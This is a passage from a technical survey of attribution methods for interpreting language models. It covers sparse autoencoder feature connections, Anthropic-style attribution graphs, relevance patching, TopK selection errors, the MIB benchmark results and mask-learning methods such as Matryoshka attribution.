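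Labels are another source of error. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that this is misleading, because most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. An attribution score multiplies the activation by a slope, so a weakly active feature can get a high score if the slope is large, even though labels are least reliable at weak activations. Before interpreting a score, it is therefore worth checking which other texts activate the feature about as strongly as the prompt does.

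Someone who already knows which concept interests them may not need a large dictionary. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) learn a single direction for a chosen concept from pairs of contrasting examples, partly to avoid splitting and absorption. On 15 tasks and ten language models, directions learned from gradients were best at changing the models' behaviour, and SAE features did much worse. Directions learned from activations were best at detecting the concept. But this approach would not find unexpected features, and finding them is the main reason to attribute outputs to a whole dictionary.

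## Attributing one feature to another

To find out how features work together, we can treat a later feature as the output to explain and attribute it to the earlier features. In the circuit for subject–verb agreement, for example, some features respond to a plural subject and others promote plural verbs. We can use this method to check whether one kind activates the other, which we could not determine from their separate scores.

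### The weight of a connection

Suppose we have an SAE at one layer and a second SAE at a later layer. Raising the activation of earlier feature i by one unit adds its direction dᵢ to the residual stream. For small changes, the layers in between turn this into J·dᵢ. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the slope of every coordinate of the later stream with respect to every coordinate of the earlier one. The later SAE then takes the dot product with eⱼ, the direction that its encoder uses to detect feature j. The weight of the connection from i to j is therefore

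Wⱼᵢ = eⱼ · J dᵢ

For example, suppose dᵢ = (1, 0), the layers turn it into (1, 0.5), and eⱼ = (0.2, 0.8). The weight is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If feature i has an activation of 2 and the baseline is zero, it contributes 1.2 to feature j.

The matrix W = EJD contains the connections between all pairs of features, where the rows of E are the later SAE's encoder directions and the columns of D are the earlier SAE's decoder directions. With 32,768 features in each SAE, W has about a billion entries. But if only 16 features in each SAE are active on a token, a graph of the active features needs just 256 of those entries. One backward pass from feature j gives the connections to it from every earlier feature.

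Strictly, the weight describes the effect on feature j's encoder score, the number the encoder computes before a rule such as ReLU or TopK determines whether the feature is active.

Part of each weight is the same on every prompt, because each layer adds its results to the stream, so J includes the identity matrix and W includes eⱼ · dᵢ. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* found that reading these fixed weights as a wiring diagram of the whole model can mislead, because even some of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in its sample of text. Weighting the connections by how often the features were active together made them easier to interpret. However, this hides inhibition, since a feature is never active together with one that it always switches off.

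The rest of J changes with the prompt and the activations, because attention, normalisation and the MLPs are nonlinear. A single gradient can therefore be a poor estimate of one feature's effect on another, for the same reasons that it can be a poor estimate of a unit's effect. Researchers have dealt with this by either integrating the gradient or making the computation between features linear.

### Integrating between two dictionaries

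Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, use integrated gradients to measure how densely the features of two SAEs are connected. They decode the earlier SAE's feature activations, run the result through the layers in between, and encode the output with the later SAE. This makes each later feature a function of the earlier ones, so they can apply integrated gradients to it.

They repeat this for many data samples and rank each connection by the root mean square of its attributions. This prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling, and rare but strong connections keep a high rank. For example, a connection that contributes 10 on 1% of samples and nothing on the rest has a mean of 0.1 but a root mean square of 1. This partly avoids the problem described in the previous section, where averages hide features used on only a few prompts. However, the ranking no longer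 shows whether a connection excites or inhibits.

The researchers then keep only the top-ranked connections. For each later feature, they zero out every earlier feature not connected to it, run the layers in between, and record the later feature's activation. After doing this for all the connected later features, they run the rest of the model and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones. The SCALAR score is the area under the curve of divergence against the number of connections kept, so a lower score means fewer connections are enough.

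Fillingham and colleagues used the score to compare kinds of SAE, mainly on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters. Jacobian SAEs, whose training penalises large slopes between features, scored about 9% better than TopK SAEs across MLPs overall, but worse in the first and last layers. The researchers also introduced Staircase SAEs, in which each layer can reuse the features of all earlier layers. Staircase SAEs scored about 60% better than TopK SAEs when the scores were divided by the number of possible connections.

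That 60% is hard to interpret. The score is divided by the number of possible connections, and a Staircase SAE has many more of these because, at the third layer, it has three times as many features as an ordinary SAE. Before the division, Staircase SAEs across blocks containing an MLP did better in the first layer and worse in the other three. The researchers warn that adding inactive features can improve the divided score. The benchmark also ranks connections with integrated gradients for every kind of SAE, so it does not test whether a different attribution method would rank them better.

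### Making the computation linear

Integration would be unnecessary if the computation between two features were linear, because the gradient would be the same everywhere on the path. Transcoders make this possible for MLPs. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few feature directions, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. The transcoder's features replace the MLP's neurons, so a connection between two features doesn't have to pass through the MLP's nonlinearity. Ge et al. and Dunefsky et al. used transcoders to find circuits in 2024.

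Anthropic's researchers use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

ŷˡ = Σ Dᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over layers k up to l

Here ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output at layer l, aᵏ is the list of feature activations at layer k, and Dᵏ→ˡ contains the directions that those features write to layer l. Training minimises the prediction error at every layer and penalises active features. The largest version for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has 30 million.

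This design shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, which the shorter graph cannot show. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph omits part of its mechanism.

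To explain a particular prompt, the researchers build a copy of the model in which:

- the transcoder replaces every MLP;
- attention weights keep the values they had in the original model on that prompt;
- the divisors used in normalisation also keep their original values;
- a constant at each layer makes up for the transcoder's error.

With its weights held constant, an attention head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds them up. With its divisor held constant, normalisation multiplies by a fixed number. The only nonlinearity left is the one that decides each feature's activation, and the researchers stop the gradient there. Each feature's encoder score is then an exact sum:

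hⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + contributions from the tokens, error terms and biases

where aᵢ is the activation of earlier feature i and wᵢⱼ is the slope from i to j. The terms aᵢwᵢⱼ are the edges of the attribution graph. Because these slopes are constant, one gradient is enough, and integrated gradients, conductance and input times gradient agree on the direct effect of one feature on another's encoder score. In this copy of the model, the edge also equals the change in that score from removing feature i while holding the other features' activations fixed.

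The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a node receives edges with weights of 3 and −1, their shares of its input are 0.75 and 0.25. If that node has a share of 0.5 in the output, the first edge accounts for 0.375 of the total influence on the output. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Influence scores ignore sign, so two paths that cancel in the model both count as important.

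### What frozen attention leaves out

The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that an attention head attends to that word because it came after "Aunt". Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features for the text after "(B)", without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Circuit Tracing* describes the graphs as "essentially useless" in cases like these.

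We could extend attribution to the attention weights. Before the softmax, the score that determines each weight is a product of two vectors, one from the position that attends and one from the position it attends to, so we could attribute the score to pairs of features. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so the researchers regard this as an open problem.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's absence can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer, so a graph for a question about a well-known person would not normally show the suppressed features. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing such prompts with prompts about unknown people, much as a second prompt can reveal an absent SAE feature.

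### How well the graphs match the model

After the corrections for one prompt, the copy matches the original model's activations and output exactly, but this is true by design, so it is not evidence that the two compute in the same way. A harder test is to run the transcoder without fixing the attention weights or correcting for errors. In this test, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The sample included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

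The researchers also tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. One graph describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features compute the last digit from the 6 and the 9, others estimate the size of the sum, and the two paths combine to give 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This agrees with the graph's separate paths. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

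In a broader test on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graphs and measured how much later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. That is reasonably good, but the experiments, like the graphs, held the attention weights fixed, so they could not detect effects that act through changes in attention.

The researchers also point out that, with attention fixed, changing a feature is almost certain to confirm its direct edges, because the experiment and the edge both measure the same linear effect. Only effects through intermediate features provide a real test. In the case studies, they usually reversed features instead of removing them, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which also makes a positive result more likely.

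When the researchers made the same change to the copy and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The copy's errors built up over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect this is partly because the copy keeps the normalisation divisors constant, whereas the original recalculates them. So a graph is a better guide to which features to test than to how large the effects will be.

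### Relevance patching and the half rule

In 2025, Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP), which linearises the original network without training a transcoder. It works like attribution patching but changes the backward pass using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Operation | Ordinary backward pass | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The divisor varies with the input | The divisor is constant |
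| Attention weight times value | Both factors vary | The weight is constant |
| Activation function σ(z) | Slope σ′(z) | Ratio σ(z)/z |
| Product g·u | Slopes u and g | Slopes u/2 and g/2 |

The ratio σ(z)/z is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (z, σ(z)). For instance, the function σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), common in language models, outputs 1.76 at z = 2. Its slope there is 1.09, so input times gradient would give 2.18. Multiplying the input by the ratio, 0.88, gives the actual output.

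The half rule corrects the double counting in the earlier product example. If y = g·u and the final output changes by r for each unit of y, input times gradient attributes r·g·u to each of g and u, for a total of 2ry, although y contributed only ry. Halving both slopes makes the total correct and matches integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

With any other baseline, the half rule is only approximate. The exact change in a product is

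gu − g′u′ = (g − g′)·(u + u′)/2 + (u − u′)·(g + g′)/2

where g′ and u′ are the baseline values. Suppose that g goes from 1 to 3 and u from 2 to 4, so the product goes from 2 to 12. The formula divides the change of 10 into 6 for g and 4 for u. Input times gradient gives 8 and 6, for a total of 14, while the half rule gives 4 and 3, for a total of 7. Attribution patching usually takes its baseline from a second prompt, so the rule can replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

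Halving also makes the estimate worse if we patch only one factor. Returning g to 1 while u stays at 4 lowers the product by 8. The ordinary gradient predicts this drop exactly, while the half rule predicts a drop of 4. But in a gated MLP, both factors depend on the same earlier units. If both factors come entirely from one earlier unit t, the product is proportional to t². Removing t lowers the product to zero, which the half rule predicts exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts a drop twice as large. The rule is therefore most useful for units that feed both sides of a product. RelP needs only one backward pass, and researchers have compared its circuits with those from integrated gradients on shared benchmarks.

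### When the active features change

A more accurate gradient cannot fix an error that occurs after the encoder score, when the SAE selects which features are active. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest scores, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8. The usual graph predicts that the second feature's activation falls by 0.2 and the third stays at zero. Instead, the third feature replaces the second, so the second activation falls from 3.0 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. The graph predicted every score correctly, but its error in the activations is almost as large as their actual change.

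*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens, using published SAEs for three small Pythia models, in pairs one layer apart. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li scaled down each active feature of the earlier SAE in turn and recorded the activations in the later one. Li's graphs used the full Jacobian of the layer in between, with nothing held constant at the position under study, unlike Anthropic's graphs.

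Removing one feature changed which features the later TopK SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in the activations. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed the selection about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

The remedy that Li proposes is to select again. If p is the list of the later features' encoder scores and Δp is the change that the graph predicts, the new prediction is

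TopK(p + Δp)

Li calls this the margin graph. A feature's margin is how far its score must move, with the other scores fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the selection. The next table compares the two graphs' errors when one feature is set to zero. An error of 0 means the prediction is exact, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

| SAE pair | Selection changes | Median error, usual graph | Median error, margin graph |
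|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Better derivatives alone made little difference. On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, recalculating the attention weights exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, reduced the usual graph's error only from 0.739 to 0.731. Recalculating them and then selecting again reduced it to 0.072. Selecting again also made five-step integrated gradients almost exact on SAEs that Li trained.

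The ReLU pair had a much smaller problem because a ReLU feature's activation rises continuously from zero. When its score rises from −0.1 to 0.1, its activation rises from 0 to 0.1. Features crossed zero in 69% of cases but accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The rule explains why TopK activations jump and ReLU activations don't, but it may not explain the entire difference in the table, because the ReLU and TopK SAEs also came from different training procedures. Li did not test JumpReLU features, which Anthropic's transcoder uses. They could cause similar errors because their activations jump from zero to their threshold, although a feature that becomes active does not force another one out.

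The margin graph is more useful for understanding the error than for saving time. For the 48 interventions at a typical position, it took 10.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while rerunning the layer exactly took 2.9 milliseconds. It also becomes less accurate as the intervention grows. When Li removed all 16 active features at once on the main pair, the margin graph had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the usual graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients with five steps, followed by selecting again, had an error of 0.124.

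### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li tested whether a graph that predicts the features better also predicts the model's output better, using subject–verb agreement and the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4. For each intervention, Li put a graph's predicted feature activations into the model at layer 4, kept the old error term, and ran the remaining layers. The output was the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one.

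| Prediction | Mean error in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Usual graph | 0.146 |
| Usual graph plus random new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change because the features can change a lot even when the activation they represent has hardly moved. In the example with three scores, swapping the second feature for the third removes 3.0 units of one direction and adds 2.9 units of another. If the directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by about 4.2, although the scores moved by at most 0.2. In the real model, the error term also changes and cancels most of this movement. Li's test kept the old error term, so nothing cancelled the movement. The usual graph avoids the problem because it misses the swap.

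Across the public TopK pairs, the swapped features alone moved the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation moved. In a further experiment, Li tried to predict features two layers later by passing only the change in the middle SAE's reconstruction through the second layer. The median error was 0.999 with the margin graph's predictions and 0.996 with the exact feature activations, so inaccurate feature predictions were not the cause. Passing the change in the residual stream through both layers, without converting it into features in between, reduced the error to 0.053.

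This affects how to read the error terms in feature circuits. Marks and colleagues treat them as constants when calculating feature gradients, and Anthropic's graphs give them no incoming edges. Both choices are reasonable for dividing up an existing activation, but an intervention on an earlier feature can change the error term too. Li's output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, and doesn't establish whether selecting again would help find more faithful circuits.

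The cutoff also affects comparisons between graphs. Li trained SAEs from several random starting points and expressed each one's directions as combinations of another's. The translated graph reproduced 85% of the connections between the first SAE's active features, measured by squared weight, when the translation used all of the second SAE's features, but only 47% when it used just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Two graphs can therefore look different mainly because features that are active in one fall just below the cutoff in the other.

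## Comparisons of attribution methods on shared benchmarks

Researchers usually test a new attribution method on models, prompts and metrics they choose themselves, so results from two papers rarely show which method is better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In its main comparison of circuits, integrated gradients did slightly better on average than a single gradient, but the ranking of methods depends on the metric, the baseline and the size of the units. Newer methods that learn which units to keep have since scored much higher on one of the benchmark's two metrics.

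### Models and tasks

The benchmark uses four open language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

| Task | What the model has to do | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama 3.1 |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter of a colour that the question itself mentions | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 |
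| Science, easy | Answer school science questions with four options | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 |
| Science, challenge | The same, with harder questions | Llama 3.1 |

GPT-2 small gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right, so studying how it does that task makes little sense. Mueller and colleagues left Qwen and Gemma out of the arithmetic task because those models split numbers into single digits.

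The benchmark pairs every prompt with a fixed second prompt. To test a circuit, the software replaces the values of everything outside it with those from the second prompt and records the logit difference between the two prompts' answers. Fixing the pairs matters because the second prompt helps define the task. If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to give the right name a higher logit than the random name. Part of the test data is hidden, and in the indirect object task it contains names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data.

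Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to perform the indirect object task using a circuit they designed. Because they know which connections belong to this circuit, they can check directly whether a method ranks those connections above the others.

### Two scores for a circuit

The benchmark uses Marks and colleagues' formula for the faithfulness f(C) of a circuit C, except that ablated components take their values from the second prompt rather than being set to their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The value can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components favouring the wrong answer can prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

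This is good if the aim is to find the components that help with a task, but bad if the aim is to explain everything the model does on it. The benchmark therefore has two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model's connections. Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is perfect for CMD. Mueller and colleagues estimate both integrals from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%, using the trapezoidal rule. Averaging over sizes avoids having to choose a threshold for each method.

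A simplified example with three sizes shows how the two scores can disagree.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness with 0% of connections | 0 | 0 |
| Faithfulness with 50% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Faithfulness with 100% | 1 | 1 |
| CPR | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| CMD | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Method B has the better CPR because its half-sized circuit exaggerates the model's preference, and it has the worse CMD for the same reason.

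Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the connections, and less than 1% lies below 1% of the connections, where a circuit is most likely to be small enough for a person to read. A useless ranking also gets some credit. If faithfulness stays at 0 until half the connections are included and then rises gradually to 1, CMD is about 0.75. Random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark.

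### One gradient against several

The table gives the CMD of circuits made from connections. "One gradient" refers to edge attribution patching, and the two integrated methods use five steps. All three methods take their baseline from the second prompt.

| Task and model | One gradient | IG-inputs | IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
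| Indirect object, Gemma 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science (easy), Gemma 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science (easy), Llama 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
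| Science (challenge), Llama 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that IG-inputs does best on average on both scores. On CMD, where lower is better, its lead over a single gradient is small, with an average of 0.068 against 0.075. It does better in four rows, worse in three and the same in four. Without one row, the indirect object task on Qwen, the single gradient is slightly ahead, averaging 0.068 against 0.073 for IG-inputs.

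On Llama, the largest model, the extra steps made the average CMD worse. Arora and colleagues, who reuse these results in a study of neuron circuits, give averages of 0.08 for one gradient, 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for IG-activations. Integration error may be part of the reason, since the integration used only five steps and Makino and colleagues often needed far more in text classifiers. This is a guess, because no one repeated the rankings with more steps.

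On the model with a designed circuit, methods are scored by the probability that they rank a true connection above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. IG-activations scored 0.81, one gradient 0.73 and IG-inputs 0.71. Exact patching of each connection scored only 0.28. It also did badly on the indirect object task in Qwen, with a CMD of 0.49, but had the best result of all on GPT-2 small, 0.02. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, which may partly explain its poor results. They also point out that patching connections separately may not predict what happens when many change together.

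*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits. This suggests that some of the error in a single set of scores is noise that a user can reduce without a new attribution formula.

### How the baseline and the units change the ranking

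The benchmark also includes single-gradient scores that use each activation's average as the baseline instead of its value on the second prompt. On GPT-2 small, this worsened the CMD for the indirect object task from 0.03 to 0.29. But on the model with the designed circuit, the average baseline scored better, with 0.78 against 0.73. The CMD test replaces activations with values from the second prompt, so it favours scores that use the same replacement. Picard and colleagues found the same effect when they changed how a test removes pixels from images.

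The size of the units can reverse the comparison between one gradient and several. These are the average CMDs for Llama 3.1 over the same tasks:

| Units | One gradient | IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components (attention heads and MLPs) | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Connections between components | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Integration helped when the units were whole components but hurt when they were connections. The large difference between the two rows is partly because the benchmark counts a component as all its outgoing connections, so a circuit of whole components can't be as small as one made of individual connections.

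A separate part of the benchmark tests which units best capture a particular concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list of options. Mueller and colleagues learned which units to replace, then checked whether the model's answer changed as expected. When the concept was the answer itself, on Gemma 2 and the easy science questions, this worked 82% of the time with ordinary activation coordinates and 70% with SAE features, averaged over layers. Overall, they found SAE features no better than ordinary coordinates. The experiment did not use gradients to score the units, so it compares types of units, not attribution methods.

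### Neurons and relevance patching

In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by using the wrong coordinates. Marks and colleagues needed many more neurons than SAE features to explain subject–verb agreement, but they counted the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. Those coordinates mix all the true neurons together. Each true neuron has its own nonlinear function, which gives it a special role in the computation that the output coordinates lack.

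Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 with the same four kinds of sentence. They computed attributions from 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring units, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs. They also measured circuit completeness.

With IG-activations, circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Relevance patching (RelP), which changes the rules of the backward pass, closed this gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. RelP used one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

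The neurons matched the SAE features even though the test allowed SAE circuits to include error terms. The researchers also used integrated gradients on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, and again found that true neurons gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates. On the two-billion-parameter model, larger SAE dictionaries did not noticeably change the size of the SAE circuits.

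RelP slightly improved circuits made from SAE features of MLP outputs, but not those made from SAE features of the residual stream. The agreement experiments left out ordinary input times gradient, so they don't show whether RelP did better because of its special rules or because ten-step integration was inaccurate. On the shared benchmark, RelP and an ordinary gradient had the same rounded average CMD for Llama, 0.08. The paper still calls RelP the best method there, and it reports only the best of several RelP variants.

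RelP kept its advantage on neurons when the baseline was zero instead of a second prompt. This is useful because ordinary text has no obvious second prompt. RelP was also better than IG-inputs at identifying connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers kept about 100,000 connections and retained over 80% of the model's performance. This worked best when they blocked gradients through the MLPs in between, so that each score measured only the direct effect of one neuron on another.

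As a further test, the researchers traced how Llama answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed groups for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Changing the activations of any group except the one for states changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. These results support the attributions, but the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and chose how strongly to change each group. They also acknowledge that 257 neurons are too many to understand easily.

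### Learned masks

All the methods so far score each unit and then keep those with the highest scores. This can fail to find the best group, even if every score is correct. Suppose three units u, v and w all go from 0 to 1, and the output is

F = min(1, u + v) + 0.4w

The output rises from 0 to 1.4. Integrated gradients gives ½ to u, ½ to v and 0.4 to w, which correctly add up to 1.4. Keeping the two units with the highest attributions, u and v, gives an output of 1. Keeping u and w gives the full 1.4, because v adds nothing once u is present.

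A learned mask searches directly for a good group of units by assigning each unit a number between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept), then training these numbers to preserve the model's behaviour with as few units as possible. But the smallest faithful circuit may leave out units that the model also uses. In the example, removing u and w still leaves an output of 1 because v takes over, while removing u and v leaves only 0.4, so the group that integrated gradients selects has better circuit completeness, though it is less faithful.

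*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, compares the two approaches on SAE features. The researchers placed only four SAEs in the model, about ten layers apart in the residual stream, and left out the error terms. They argue that error terms can make a bad SAE look good, because the information the SAE misses goes into the error term, which counts as a single unit.

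Learned masks needed fewer features than integrated gradients for the same faithfulness on all the tasks. One learned circuit was 95% faithful with fewer than 20 features. The difference was small for subject–verb agreement and large for predicting the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary, where integrated gradients never recovered half of the performance. Both methods had circuit completeness close to the ideal value of 0, and integrated gradients was sometimes slightly better, possibly for the reason in the example.

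Faithfulness somewhat favours the masks, because training pushed the circuit's logit difference towards the model's, which is almost what faithfulness measures. Better evidence that the mask found something real is an error the researchers predicted. The dictionary circuit relied on features for repeated words, which suggested that the model checks whether a name appears twice but not whether it is a key. The researchers therefore wrote a dictionary in which the name appears only as a value. Python would report an error, but the model gave a 66% probability to a wrong numerical answer and only 8% to the error message.

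### Matryoshka attribution

Most mask-learning methods need a penalty to control the circuit's size, and a new mask for every size. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead learns one ordering of the units that should work at all sizes. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls. The scores start at zero, and each training step works as follows:

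1. Pick a random number k of units to keep, from 1 to one less than the total N, and a random pair of prompts.
2. Turn each unit's score sᵢ into a mask value αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and c is the number that makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with every unit set to αᵢ times the value it computes on the first prompt plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on the second.
4. Compute the loss, and use its gradient to update the scores.

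For example, if two units have scores of 1 and −1 and k = 1, then c is 0 and the mask values are 0.73 and 0.27. If keeping more of the second unit would improve the result more than keeping more of the first, the second unit's score rises and the first unit's score falls.

The link to integrated gradients mentioned earlier comes from the first training step, when all the scores are zero and every mask value equals t = k/N. Let gᵢ(t) be the slope of the output with respect to unit i's mask value at that point, and let ḡ(t) be the average slope over all units. Because the mask values must add up to k, increasing one reduces the others, and only the difference from the average affects the score. The slope of σ is t(1 − t), so the expected first update is proportional to

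∫₀¹ t(1 − t) · [gᵢ(t) − ḡ(t)] dt

apart from an error of order 1/N. This is a weighted integrated gradient with the average subtracted. The path runs from the second prompt's activations at t = 0 to the original ones at t = 1. It is straight in the mask values but not necessarily in the activations, because each unit recomputes its value as earlier units change. Picking k from a different distribution changes the weights, and one choice makes them equal.

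The proof assumes ordinary gradient descent, but the main experiments on whole components and connections used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update. With its usual settings, Adam's first update depends only on the sign of each difference. A unit that is far above average on 40% of the path and slightly below on 60% would get a negative score, although its integral could be strongly positive. For finer units such as neurons and SAE features, Arora and colleagues changed a setting so that the update also depended on the size of the difference, which worked better on neurons.

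### Matryoshka attribution on the benchmark

Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the hidden test data, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. In the researchers' own tests on public data, it also beat every method they compared for both components and connections, by statistically significant margins. For whole components, it needed 500 backward passes per task, while integrated gradients with ten steps needed between 1,000 and 10,000.

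However, a CPR of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits prefer the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does, because the method's training maximises the logit difference. Since |1 − f| is never less than f − 1, the average CMD of these circuits must be at least about 4.6. Random circuits score around 0.7, so the winning circuits are much worse than random ones on CMD, the benchmark's second score. Training with a loss that matches the model's logit difference could give a better CMD, but the aim would then be to find circuits that reproduce the model's preference rather than maximise it.

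Because CPR has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits, Arora and colleagues introduce another score, compactness. For each circuit size, they calculate the share of prompts on which the circuit still gives the original answer a higher logit than the second prompt's answer. They then average this share over the logarithm of the size, so that going from 10 units to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A logit difference of 0.1 counts the same as one of 10, so making a positive difference larger doesn't raise the score.

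Integrated gradients did well on this score. Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR for every kind of unit, including MLP neurons and SAE features, but its compactness was slightly below or above that of integrated gradients, depending on the unit. Picking small values of k more often during training let it beat integrated gradients on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat. Two older mask-learning methods, trained for one size, had high CPR but lower compactness than even input times gradient. Training them at many sizes improved both scores but took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka attribution, which still did better.

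In the tests on SAE features, the researchers scored features of Llama's MLP outputs separately at each token and gave each error term its own score. Integrated gradients used ten steps on each of 500 examples, or 5,000 backward passes, the same number as Matryoshka training. Its strong compactness therefore did not depend on extra computation.

The experiments also help answer whether conductance works better than IG-inputs. The researchers report that the two gave very similar results on the benchmark, which suggests that the choice between them matters little for whole components, though not necessarily for neurons or SAE features. Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly and differed mostly on MLPs. Nanda and others had also found gradient estimates unreliable for some MLPs.

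### SAE features and interventions

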